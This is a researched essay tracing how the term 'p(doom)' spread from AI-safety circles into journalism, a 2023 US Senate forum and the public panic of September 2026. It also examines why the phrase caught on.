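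Roose compared p(doom) to a Rorschach test, in which a psychologist asks people what they see in an inkblot. On this view, a person's answer is supposed to be about AI but reveals more about how far they trust humans to handle a powerful technology. In Valuetainment's retelling, for example, Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, put his p(doom) at zero and explained that he was more worried about governments interfering with AI too early. That worry doesn't justify a zero, since AI could be dangerous even if governments did overreach, so his answer makes more sense as a statement of which side he was on.

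Other outlets followed within a day. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) appeared on 7 December, with the brackets misplaced in the headline. The writer introduced p(doom) as new slang, next to "rizz", which Oxford had just made its word of the year, and suggested that the strangers at Roose's parties might really have been asking for the "pee room". As an example of a real answer, the writer gave Christiano's from "a podcast", which was his appearance on Bankless more than seven months earlier.

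Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* also came out in December, on the 7th. Some citations date it to 12 July 2023, probably because someone swapped the day and the month. It can't be from July, because it quotes Roose's article and places Shear's three days at OpenAI "last month".

With the corrected date, ABC's report is the only one from July, and the American articles come five months later, clustered around one column. The mistaken July date would make it appear that journalists in Australia and the United States had noticed the same craze independently in the same week. Business Insider and Fast Company both quoted Roose as their evidence that the question was everywhere, and Valuetainment did the same early in 2024. The three outlets added no evidence for his claim, but they did bring the term to many more readers.

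### How the articles explained the term

*The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, an article in the British weekly *The Spectator*, opens with the p(doom) question and calls it a "pseudo-scientific" way of expressing the strength of a belief. It is the most hostile of these explanations but in one respect the most careful, because it tells readers roughly how soon the doom is supposed to come.

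| Outlet | How people give the answer | What "doom" means | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Percentage | AI turns on humanity, by itself or because people deploy it | Not stated |
| Business Insider | Score out of 100 | AI destroys humanity | Not stated |
| Fast Company | Score from 0 to 100 | AI eliminates humankind | Not stated |
| The Spectator | Number from 0 to 1 | A superintelligence kills all humans | "In the coming decades" |

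None of the four explanations makes clear whether the number assumes that somebody first builds AGI.

Readers could also misread a score because publications used different scales. A p(doom) of 0.1 means 10% on The Spectator's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, but 0.1% on Business Insider's, which runs from 0 to 100. Business Insider's own writer gave a personal p(doom) of "maybe 0.05" and called it very low. That is one chance in 2,000 on the 100-point scale, but one in 20 as an ordinary probability. The writer had used 5 as an example of a low score a few lines earlier and may have meant 5%. Readers could not tell which was intended, though this may not matter because the passage was a joke about humanity's ability to invent alcohol-free hard seltzer.

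Business Insider's example did not fit its definition either. The article defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but illustrated it with Christiano's estimate of the probability that AI would take over and kill *most* humans, an outcome he had chosen with some care.

Business Insider and Fast Company both called p(doom) a "score", which makes 15% look like a low mark out of 100. Fast Company described Khan's 15 as "quite calm-ish". But 15% is only slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with a die, and few people would feel calm about a roll if a six meant that everyone died. Fast Company also called p(doom) an "unequivocal" way to show where you stand, but later acknowledged that the definition of doom and the manner of an AI takeover complicate the figure.

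Business Insider told its readers that a high p(doom) makes you a doomer, someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly. That definition combines a prediction about AI with an opinion about what people should do, and someone can hold one without the other. In ABC's earlier article, Walsh was not worried about superintelligence, but he thought the industry was moving too fast and wanted companies to pause the release of AI to the public. Fast Company gave Dario Amodei's p(doom) as 10 to 25 percent, yet he runs Anthropic, an AI company.

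The Spectator went further, writing that people with a high p(doom) who otherwise seem intelligent argue that there is little point in having children or planning for the future. Some people may have said so, but Bengio drew the opposite conclusion from his own worries. After nearly forty years of making AI more capable, he was spending his time trying to slow it down.

Several of the journalists who explained the question also answered it. The Business Insider writer did, and Fast Company listed Roose and Casey Newton, who present the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork*, at about 5% each. Their numbers appeared alongside those of Amodei and of Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. Fast Company called p(doom) a common scale for "AI experts and average know-nothings".

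Fast Company added that most people active in AI had volunteered a number, even if they thought the question was stupid. That was surely an exaggeration, since many thousands of people work in AI and the article named fewer than a dozen. It also cited a survey in which AI engineers gave an average p(doom) of 40%. That average can't be interpreted without knowing how the question was worded, how many engineers answered and how the surveyors found them.

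### Dinners and house parties

The articles all described people asking the question socially. Roose wrote that it had become a common icebreaker among technology workers in San Francisco. At two events that year, a stranger had asked for his p(doom) as casually as if asking the way to the bathroom. Levie told him it came up in "almost every dinner conversation".

This is thin evidence that the statistic was sweeping Silicon Valley. Two events in a year is not many for a technology columnist, and people who meet a reporter known for covering AI are likely to bring up AI. Levie's remark is better evidence of how far the habit had spread, because he had no stake in the fear. He put the probability at zero and still kept hearing the question at dinner, so it was not confined to people who worried about the answer.

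*The doom scale*, a later opinion piece by Levin for the Israeli business site Calcalist, gives similar evidence. Levin describes a party at a San Francisco mansion whose ten residents all worked in technology, most of them in AI. Soon after she joined a group in the living room, someone asked, "So what's your p-doom?" She had worked at an AI start-up in the area for almost a year and had heard the question many times as a casual conversation opener. Like Roose and Levie, she was describing a small and unusual set of people, and none of the three gives any reason to think that people elsewhere were asking the question.

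Kruel had to write a long email to ask professors a similar question. At these parties a few words were enough, because a guest puzzled by a high answer could ask what the other person meant. Newspaper readers saw the same number in a list, with no way to ask the person who gave it.

### March 2024, and how mainstream the term had become

The term appeared in a magazine headline on 4 March 2024, when *The Spectator* published Sean Thomas's article "Are we ready for P(doom)?" A week later, Marantz (2024) profiled people worried about AI catastrophe in *Among the AI Doomsayers*, written for *The New Yorker*. The profile became a standard reference for the 0% p(doom) of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known opponents of slowing AI down. The podcasts of early 2023 had given hours to one person's reasons for expecting catastrophe, but a year later the press was covering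 the people who held such views and the estimates they exchanged.

Fast Company declared in December 2023 that p(doom) had "broken into the mainstream", which looks premature in light of later events. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss and calculate the risk of extinction. It said the debate over p(doom) had been "esoteric" until that week. In October 2026 Harford described the term as "suddenly mainstream".

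When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that his post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Views are a crude measure, since one person can account for several and many people scroll past without reading. Still, the coverage of 2023 had evidently left most of the public unaware of the question. It had made p(doom) familiar to people who followed technology news, and to the journalists who would later explain it again to a larger audience.

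## How did it reach Congress and general news?

On 6 December 2023, the day the *New York Times* published Roose's column, Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked seventeen people for their p(doom) in a closed meeting. The public knows about their answers only from participants who talked to reporters afterwards, some by name and some anonymously. Most people outside the technology world first heard of such estimates in September 2026, when a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction above 10%.

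### The Senate's doomsday forum

Schumer had announced a series of private "AI Insight Forums" in June 2023, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough. In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, written for the news site Tech Policy Press, Miller (2023) pieced together who attended each forum and what they discussed. The eighth was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer hosted it with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, and two other senators came for at least part of the morning.

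Seven of the seventeen participants came from companies or investment firms. They included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness; and Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Five worked at universities, among them Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The other five came from think tanks, non-profits and the trade union movement, and included Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

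According to Miller, Schumer began by giving each participant thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI. Miller reports no definition of either term, and the two numbers need not add up to 100%. For example, someone who takes "hope" to mean a flourishing future might give 10% to doom and 40% to hope, leaving 50% for futures that are neither.

Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* gives a shorter account, from people in the room, in which Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom). Axios explained the term as the probability that AGI would be "disastrous for humanity", which is broader than extinction because many disasters would leave most people alive. One participant, who asked not to be named, called the experience "kind of surreal" and said that people either gave widely varying answers or declined to answer.

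The two reports may share some sources. But Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up, and Russell and Bourgon both discussed the question with Miller on the record, so there is little doubt that Schumer asked it. The thirty-second limit and the p(hope) appear only in Miller's account. Schumer declined to tell Axios his own number.

The p(doom) question does not appear in the official record. Schumer may have added it while delivering his opening statement, or asked it afterwards. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and said that the goal was not to cause panic. He raised the possibility that AI could help someone create a deadly pathogen, and he asked participants for new comparisons to replace fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed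 four points on which he thought everyone could agree, including the importance of alignment research for reducing existential risk. Neither statement gives any probabilities.

### What the participants answered

Nobody has published a list of the answers. Three participants described theirs to Miller, and none of the three offered a single figure.

Bourgon said his p(doom) was somewhere in the double digits but that he saw little use in a more precise figure. He said the probability was unacceptably high whether the danger was a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette. Those odds are 50%, 25% and about 17%. In his view all three would justify the same response, and a senator deciding whether to act could reasonably have taken that as a complete answer.

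Russell rejected the question, saying that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem" and that the people in the room were not trying to predict the weather. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but senators can pass laws that change the risk. It is still possible to estimate what senators will probably do, and many people's p(doom)s include such a guess. But his complaint had more force in this room than at a San Francisco dinner, because the person asking for the forecast could help change the outcome.

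Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, said her p(doom) for AGI was roughly the same as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. That sounds like a very small number, though she avoided naming one.

Russell told Miller that some people had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. He found this disappointing and was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

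This claim is hard to check because it comes from one participant, who had signed the March letter calling for a pause. Even if he counted correctly, those who answered zero may have been sincere, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. People with a financial interest don't always answer zero, either. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly given 10 to 25 percent that year. Kaplan's and Mądry's answers to the senators are not public.

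Participants also argued about whether AGI was the right danger to discuss. Okezue Bell, president of the non-profit Fidutam, told Miller that this was among the most contentious topics of the day. Fidutam had pointed to discrimination and disinformation, which it feared could "snowball" into larger threats. A p(doom) for AGI leaves out much of what concerns people with this view.

### The written statements

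Participants had also submitted written statements, which are listed in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Bourgon (2023) explains in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that the organisers had asked for up to five pages in advance. Participants had therefore finished their statements before Schumer asked his question, and could choose how to describe the danger.

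Bourgon argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Expecting something usually means thinking it more likely than not, so this was in one way a stronger claim than "double digits", although he may mean more by doom than losing control. Bengio (2023) opened *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* with the speed of progress, recalling that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

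The sceptics also wrote about probability, mainly to criticise other people's estimates. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, objected that those who predict the end of humanity offer little or no data, and warned that their alarm could lead to bad regulation. Ng, who runs an investment fund for AI companies, described "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He also compared AI to electricity, a comparison Schumer would soon ask everyone to avoid. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, said it was misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God. According to a summary of Omaar's argument, new technologies have often led people to claim that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control.

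"Overhyped" means that the true chance is lower than people say, but not how much lower. Ng could have written the same words with a p(doom) of zero or of 1%, and his answer to Schumer's question would in principle have shown which.

After the session, Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* also reports that he described the panel as calmer than the many experts who had spoken out in public. Young wanted something more detailed than a choice between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level". He said there were many gradations in between, and he hoped for a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. A p(doom) can't provide that, because it leaves out disasters that fall short of doom.

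The hosts said committees would now turn what they had learned into legislation. Rounds told Axios that the group was considering five or six bills but would not name them. In the reported remarks, no senator connected those plans to anyone's p(doom).

### Lina Khan and the open hearings

Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had given her figure of 15% about a month before the forum. She appears to have said it to Roose and Newton on *Hard Fork*, around the time she toured Silicon Valley. She visited the San Francisco office of the start-up investor Y Combinator, whose *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more*, dated 7 November 2023, places the tour in the previous week. The figure was her personal guess, and the commission had no official estimate of the risk of extinction.

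Senators had also heard about existential risk in public that year, when Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match people's broad abilities. Those estimates concerned timing, and an earlier date does not by itself indicate the chance of catastrophe. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, reused part of his July testimony for the December forum.

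The term p(doom) was evidently still new to the Senate in December. Participants told Miller that it was "surreal" and "mind boggling" for it to come up there, and they would probably not have reacted that way if senators had been using it in hearings all year. Bourgon found it encouraging because it meant people were taking the subject seriously enough to ask.

### The 2024 lull and the rock label

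The alarm of 2023 had faded by the summer of 2024, when Wallace-Wells published the essay *How Long Will A.I.'s 'Slop' Era Last?* in the *New York Times*. He asked readers whether they remembered "the season of A.I. doom", meaning the spring of 2023, when the technology's "godfathers" were warning of existential risk and researchers were suggesting a 10% chance of extinction. By the time he wrote, financial analysts were asking whether AI would ever earn back its costs, and one had calculated that annual investment exceeded projected profits by hundreds of billions of dollars. Other people were complaining that AI was filling the internet with "slop", low-quality text and images that included advice to put glue on pizza.

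That is one writer's impression, and he didn't count articles, but it fits the events of 2026, when many people reacted to the danger as if it were news. The lull was mostly in public attention. People who worked on the problem were still worried, and Leike had left OpenAI over safety in May 2024, weeks before the essay.

On 8 May, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard announced a new label, p(doom) Records, on Instagram (Gizzhead, *Gizz announces new p(doom) record label*, 2024). It replaced the band's earlier label, KGLW. Spin (2024) printed the name as "(p)doom Records", misplacing the brackets as Business Insider's headline had five months earlier.

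The stated purpose of King Gizzard's label, P(Doom) Records, had nothing to do with AI. In The Line of Best Fit's *GUM and King Gizzard's Ambrose Kenny-Smith announce collaborative album, III Times*, the band describes the label as a way to release its own records and those of its friends for as long as people keep listening. The first release was an album by band member Ambrose Kenny-Smith and his friend Jay Watson. The label was still active in April 2026, when Griffiths (2026) reported in *Body Type Sign to King Gizzard's Label P(Doom) Records* that it had signed another Australian band, Body Type.

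The notation is so distinctive that the band almost certainly took it from discussions of AI. But fans could buy the records without knowing what p(doom) meant, so the label's name is better evidence that the phrase had become recognisable slang than that the public had started asking the question.

### Sydney and *The AI Doc*

The question also reached policy conferences. The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025) describes a session on 4 December 2025 at a conference run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, put P(doom) close to 100%, arguing that nobody can indefinitely control something much smarter than themselves. Daisy McGregor, who leads UK policy at Anthropic, said hers was above zero but lower than it had been.

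McGregor had worked for the British government in late 2023, when it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She said her estimate was quite high then because models were improving in large jumps and governments had neither acted nor acquired any expertise. Since then, she said, governments had set up safety institutes and begun testing models before release. She gave the direction in which her estimate had moved and her reasons, but no percentage. By then she had left the government for an AI company.

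The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, from producers of the Oscar-winning *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, was meant for a much larger audience. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who became known through the Netflix social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*, appears in the film and said the aim was to reach people in places like Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas. Ted Tremper, one of the documentary's producers, persuaded Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis to give interviews.

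The director, Daniel Roher, appears on screen, worried about becoming a father. His wife is six months pregnant, and he asks whether this is a terrible time to have a child. Harris answers that he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to make it to high school. The exchange raises some of the same concerns as the p(doom) question and gives a rough timeframe, but viewers can follow it without knowing any probability theory.

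Liron Shapira put the numerical version of the question to Harris and Tremper when they promoted the film on his podcast, Doom Debates, where he asks guests for their p(doom). Harris said that without a change of course the world was heading for "the bad future". Shapira asked whether that meant 50% or more, and Harris agreed that it was more than 50%. Quoting this as "Harris's p(doom) is over 50%" would leave out the condition that the world stays on its current course, which the film aimed to change.

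### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He did not give a probability.

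Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he repeated Coxon's phrase "earnestly believe" and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

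Hubinger was not answering an interviewer, and the words CBS quoted do not include "p(doom)". Journalists added the term, much as ABC had done for Bengio in 2023. His estimate was unusually clear for a p(doom) estimate. It specified the death of all humans within ten years, and it did not assume that anyone would build AGI first. But the ">" sign set only a minimum, so someone who thought the chance was 60% could truthfully have written the same thing.

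Even so, the estimate changed as people repeated it. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) dropped the "more than". The article reported Hubinger's deadline correctly, but the summary at the top gave it as "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post word for word and a few lines later described it as a prediction about 2030. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, which run to 2036, and the two deadlines had merged. The earlier deadline makes the claim more frightening, because if a 10% risk is spread evenly over the period, ending the period in 2030 more than doubles the risk in each year. L'Express kept the ten years but credited the 10% to Coxon.

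Reporters had to explain the jargon quickly. On 9 September, Axios published Scribner's (2026) guide, *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Scribner warned readers that "doom" means different things to different people and that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds. Fast Company, by contrast, had called p(doom) "unequivocal" in 2023.

Scribner was less careful elsewhere in his guide. One heading reads "What are the odds of p(doom)?", which literally means the probability of a probability. Under it, he listed estimates from Yampolskiy's 99.99% down to LeCun's view that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". LeCun also called any figure a wild guess. Hinton, who gave 10–20%, had similarly told CNN in August that such figures were gut feelings.

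The guide also includes a chart from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. "Catastrophic harm" is a much lower bar than extinction, though the percentages look like p(doom) estimates.

The subject soon reached publications that seldom cover AI theory. *How AI 'Could kill us all'* appeared in Tom's Guide, a site that mostly helps people choose gadgets, after the writer's mother texted her to ask why a researcher would say such a thing. By then Coxon's post had 164.8 million views. The article's definition of p(doom) required only a threat to human survival, a lower bar than Hubinger's definition, which required the death of all humans.

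Some people suspected a marketing stunt. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated use of fear. Coxon had denied in advance that it was a stunt. Hubinger's figure was also in line with what Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been saying for years, so the share sale isn't needed to explain it.

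Axios thought that insiders and the public heard the same number differently. Inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This explains well why the figure caused a panic, but it doesn't show that the public misunderstood Hubinger. He was raising an alarm when he said that he earnestly believed the danger was real and that his company had no plan to deal with it, and people understood it that way.

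Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". CBS asked the British government's AI Security Institute about Coxon's claims. In the reply CBS quoted, a Cabinet Office spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed the 10% figure, but said that the risks did not stop at national borders and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models.

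Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* lists the singer Sheryl Crow among those who reacted with alarm. Scripps News, an American broadcaster, observed that the numbers sounded precise and asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Nate Soares of MIRI told its reporter that he literally meant "the last human drawing the last breath" and considered this the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

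In Britain, Hinton appeared that week on *Newsnight*, a BBC current affairs programme. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem "an unreasonable estimate". Asked to confirm that he meant it, he said yes, and added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. The outcome, period and percentage were the same as in Hubinger's post, so Hinton was closer to giving a second opinion on Hubinger's estimate than to making a new one.

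## Why did it catch on?

"P(doom)" was fourteen years old when ABC News explained it to its readers in July 2023. Public alarm about AI best explains the timing. Alarm rose in 2023, faded in 2024 and returned in September 2026, and the term's fame rose and fell with it. But alarm does not explain why people took up this term when newspapers already had "existential risk". The most likely reason is that each person can answer the p(doom) question with something short that a reporter can print. The joke in the phrase, the survey percentages already in circulation, the wish to belong and the work of campaigners may also have helped, though the evidence for them is weaker.

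### What people have counted

Nobody appears to have published data on how often people search for "p(doom)" over time. The nearest available figures cover related terms or AI news in general. A yearly count of LessWrong posts containing the term would be a better test, because it would show when the term became common inside the community. Daily views of its Wikipedia article would show when outsiders began to look it up. Search engine hit counts can't replace these measures, because they are rough estimates that change with the engine's index.

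The rival term, "existential risk", has a longer record in the press. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing the term together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. Around 200 came from UK newspapers, the earliest from 2007. The number about existential risk from AI is probably lower, because her search would also have matched articles that called climate change an existential risk and mentioned AI in passing. Even so, British newspapers had been printing the term in connection with AI for about sixteen years before ABC explained p(doom).

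In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles about AI in general from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Media attention rose tenfold after the release. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. If artists warn against AI-generated images, for example, the software labels the sentence "Warning" and marks the artists as the speakers. They compared how often each label occurred before and after the release, and found that coverage had come to centre more on experts and political leaders and to link AI more closely with danger.

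The tenfold estimate may be somewhat too high. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and they left out subscription sites such as the *New York Times*. They also do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. Their data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement and six weeks before ABC's report, so the data cover the press just before p(doom) appeared in it.

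Extinction was a minor theme in that press. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts news coverage of AI risks by type, and existential risks account for 6.7% of the North American sample and 9.0% of the European one. In North America, societal risks account for 50.9% and risks to legal and other rights for 32.9%. The North American shares add up to more than 100%, so an article could evidently count under several headings. The impression that extinction dominated media coverage in 2023 probably comes from the most striking headlines.

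Two sets of search figures measure public interest more directly. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found that searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years, but only to about the level of searches about colonising the moon. The writer judged the graph by eye and could not tell whether ChatGPT's release had made any difference. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* reported that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September 2026 compared with the month before. Searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools rose by more than 500%. These figures come from Google Trends, which shows relative interest, so searches for "will AI kill us all?" may have risen from almost nothing. The people typing that phrase were also asking the question without the jargon.

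### Alarm

The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 and the scientists' warnings frightened people, who then wanted to know how large the danger was. The timing fits, since ABC's report came four months after GPT-4's release and about ten weeks after Hinton left Google.

But famous scientists had raised the alarm before. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. By the following year, as Nerlich recounts, newspapers were quoting Elon Musk's description of AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat". The term p(doom) was already five years old in 2014, but there is no sign that these warnings made it popular. One difference by 2023 was that readers could try the technology themselves. ChatGPT had over a million users within days of its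 release, and the Columbia Journalism Review dates the real growth in coverage to January and February 2023.

The years after 2023 also fit this explanation. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) recalls that asking people for their p(doom) became almost common, even outside Silicon Valley, and that "the panic settled" once the shock of ChatGPT wore off. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Both accounts are impressions rather than counts, but they agree with each other and with the summer 2024 essay on "slop".

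Warnings do not always cause alarm, though. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril". His post reached about a million views in two days. Coxon's post, seven months later, passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Americans had meanwhile turned against the industry for other reasons. Polls first showed majority opposition to data centres in February and March. In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about the price of electricity. If Lichtenberg is right, resentment over electricity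 bills helped Coxon's warning about extinction to spread.

These view counts measure attention to the warnings, and many people who saw Coxon's post may never have met the term p(doom). Alarm by itself would not have favoured one expression over another, and it was making both p(doom) and the older term "existential risk" more familiar. Heaven's June 2023 article on the state of the debate used the older term in its headline, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*.

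### A question with a short answer

P(doom) never replaced "existential risk", because it refers to a person's estimate of the danger rather than the danger itself. A journalist can ask a guest "What's your p(doom)?" and get an answer, whereas "What's your existential risk?" makes no sense. Getting a number with that term or its abbreviation, "x-risk", takes a longer question, like the ones Kruel emailed to professors.

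"Doom" is also easier for outsiders to understand than "existential." The journalist Andy Martin remarked in the *Independent* in 2022 that "existential" used to refer to personal angst and had come to refer to the fate of the planet. When Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

The word "doom" seems to have helped the question spread, because anyone who hears "p(doom)" can guess that the subject is grim. People who work on AI safety also ask one another "What are your timelines?", meaning when they expect AGI or some other milestone. That question is just as short and can be answered with a date or a number of years, but an outsider could take it for a question about deadlines at work.

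The question also takes no training to answer, since anyone can say 15%, or zero. Channel 24's *З якою ймовірністю штучний інтелект знищить людство*, a Ukrainian article that retells Roose's column, says the term lets people state their position on AI without going into the difficulties of defining existential risk. This makes it a good conversation starter, because two people can exchange numbers without first agreeing on a definition, although a forecaster would call it a defect that nobody knows what event the number refers to.

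The answers also suit the press. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied how Norwegian newspapers had covered three foreign crises, and proposed factors that make an event more likely to become news, including bad news, reference to elite people and lack of ambiguity. A p(doom) from a famous scientist has the first two, and a percentage at least looks unambiguous. Reporters on AI already relied heavily on a few scholars. Ryazanov and colleagues cite work by Brennen and others on thirty years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space.

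People's interest in bad news may also have helped. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Matthew Hutson says that people are naturally more inclined to engage with threatening news than with the bright side of AI. He also mentions an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that many were sensational and focused on warnings. This research makes a preference for a famous person's number plausible, but none of it tests whether a story with a percentage is more likely to run than the same story without one.

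The label "p(doom)" lets a journalist compare people who used different words and perhaps had different outcomes in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) introduces it as a term that critics and optimists share. Musk had put the risk that AI could destroy the world as high as 20%, and Axios explains that he would therefore "put p(doom) as high as 20%". The label is also easy to use in other languages. Channel 24 left "p(doom)" in Latin letters in a Ukrainian text, and Madata's *Η νέα μόδα Ρ(doom)* did the same in a Greek one.

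The question was just as short in 2009, and the answers would have been just as easy to rank, so its form cannot explain why it stayed obscure for years. The form began to matter once reporters wanted a number and prominent people were willing to give one.

Stating the risk as a number may also have put people off. King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that explicit probabilities are "just weird to most people", and that attaching them to a claim that already sounds strange makes it easy to reject both. He notes that people convinced the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without building the public case around personal probabilities. Axios similarly describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. The searches of September 2026 support King to some extent, since frightened people asked Google whether AI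 would kill them, not how likely it was. But a percentage that doesn't persuade readers can still make a good headline, because even someone who thinks 20% is nonsense may click on it.

### The joke

It is awkward to ask a near-stranger how likely it is that everyone will die. "What's your p(doom)?" combines a comic-book word with mathematical notation, so the other person can treat it as a joke or as a serious question. This probably helped it spread at the dinners and house parties of 2023. Harford notes that the most common use of predictions is small talk. Guessing who will win the Champions League feels more intelligent than discussing the weather, and he calls such guesses "cognitive snack food". P(doom) can also be small talk, which would explain why Levie kept hearing it over dinner even though he thought there was no danger.

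The evidence that the term began as a joke is weaker. Android Authority writes that it started as a tongue-in-cheek way to quantify a person's worry, and *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) calls it a phrase "once considered a dark joke". Neither gives an early example, and journalists may have inferred the joke from the sound of the phrase.

Humour cannot explain the timing either, since the phrase would have been about as funny in 2015. The joke also works only if listeners have already heard that AI might destroy humanity. By 2023 a guest at a San Francisco party could assume that the others had, because of the same events that had caused the alarm.

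A tone that seems light to insiders can appall other people. Hubinger put an exclamation mark after the statement that AI could kill all humans, and Harford wonders whether this "maniacally cheery" punctuation was one reason Hubinger's post drew such a strong reaction.

### Survey percentages

Some readers had seen percentages for the chance of human extinction before most journalists had heard of p(doom). In March 2023, Tristan Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin said in a talk called "The AI Dilemma" that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because humans could not control AI. The claim came from a 2022 survey. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a closely related result from 738 researchers at two academic AI conferences, 48% of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

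In early May, Fortune (2023) reported another figure, from a survey published by Stanford University in which 36% of researchers said that entrusting important decisions to advanced AI could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe". A hurried reader could easily mistake that share of researchers for the probability of a catastrophe.

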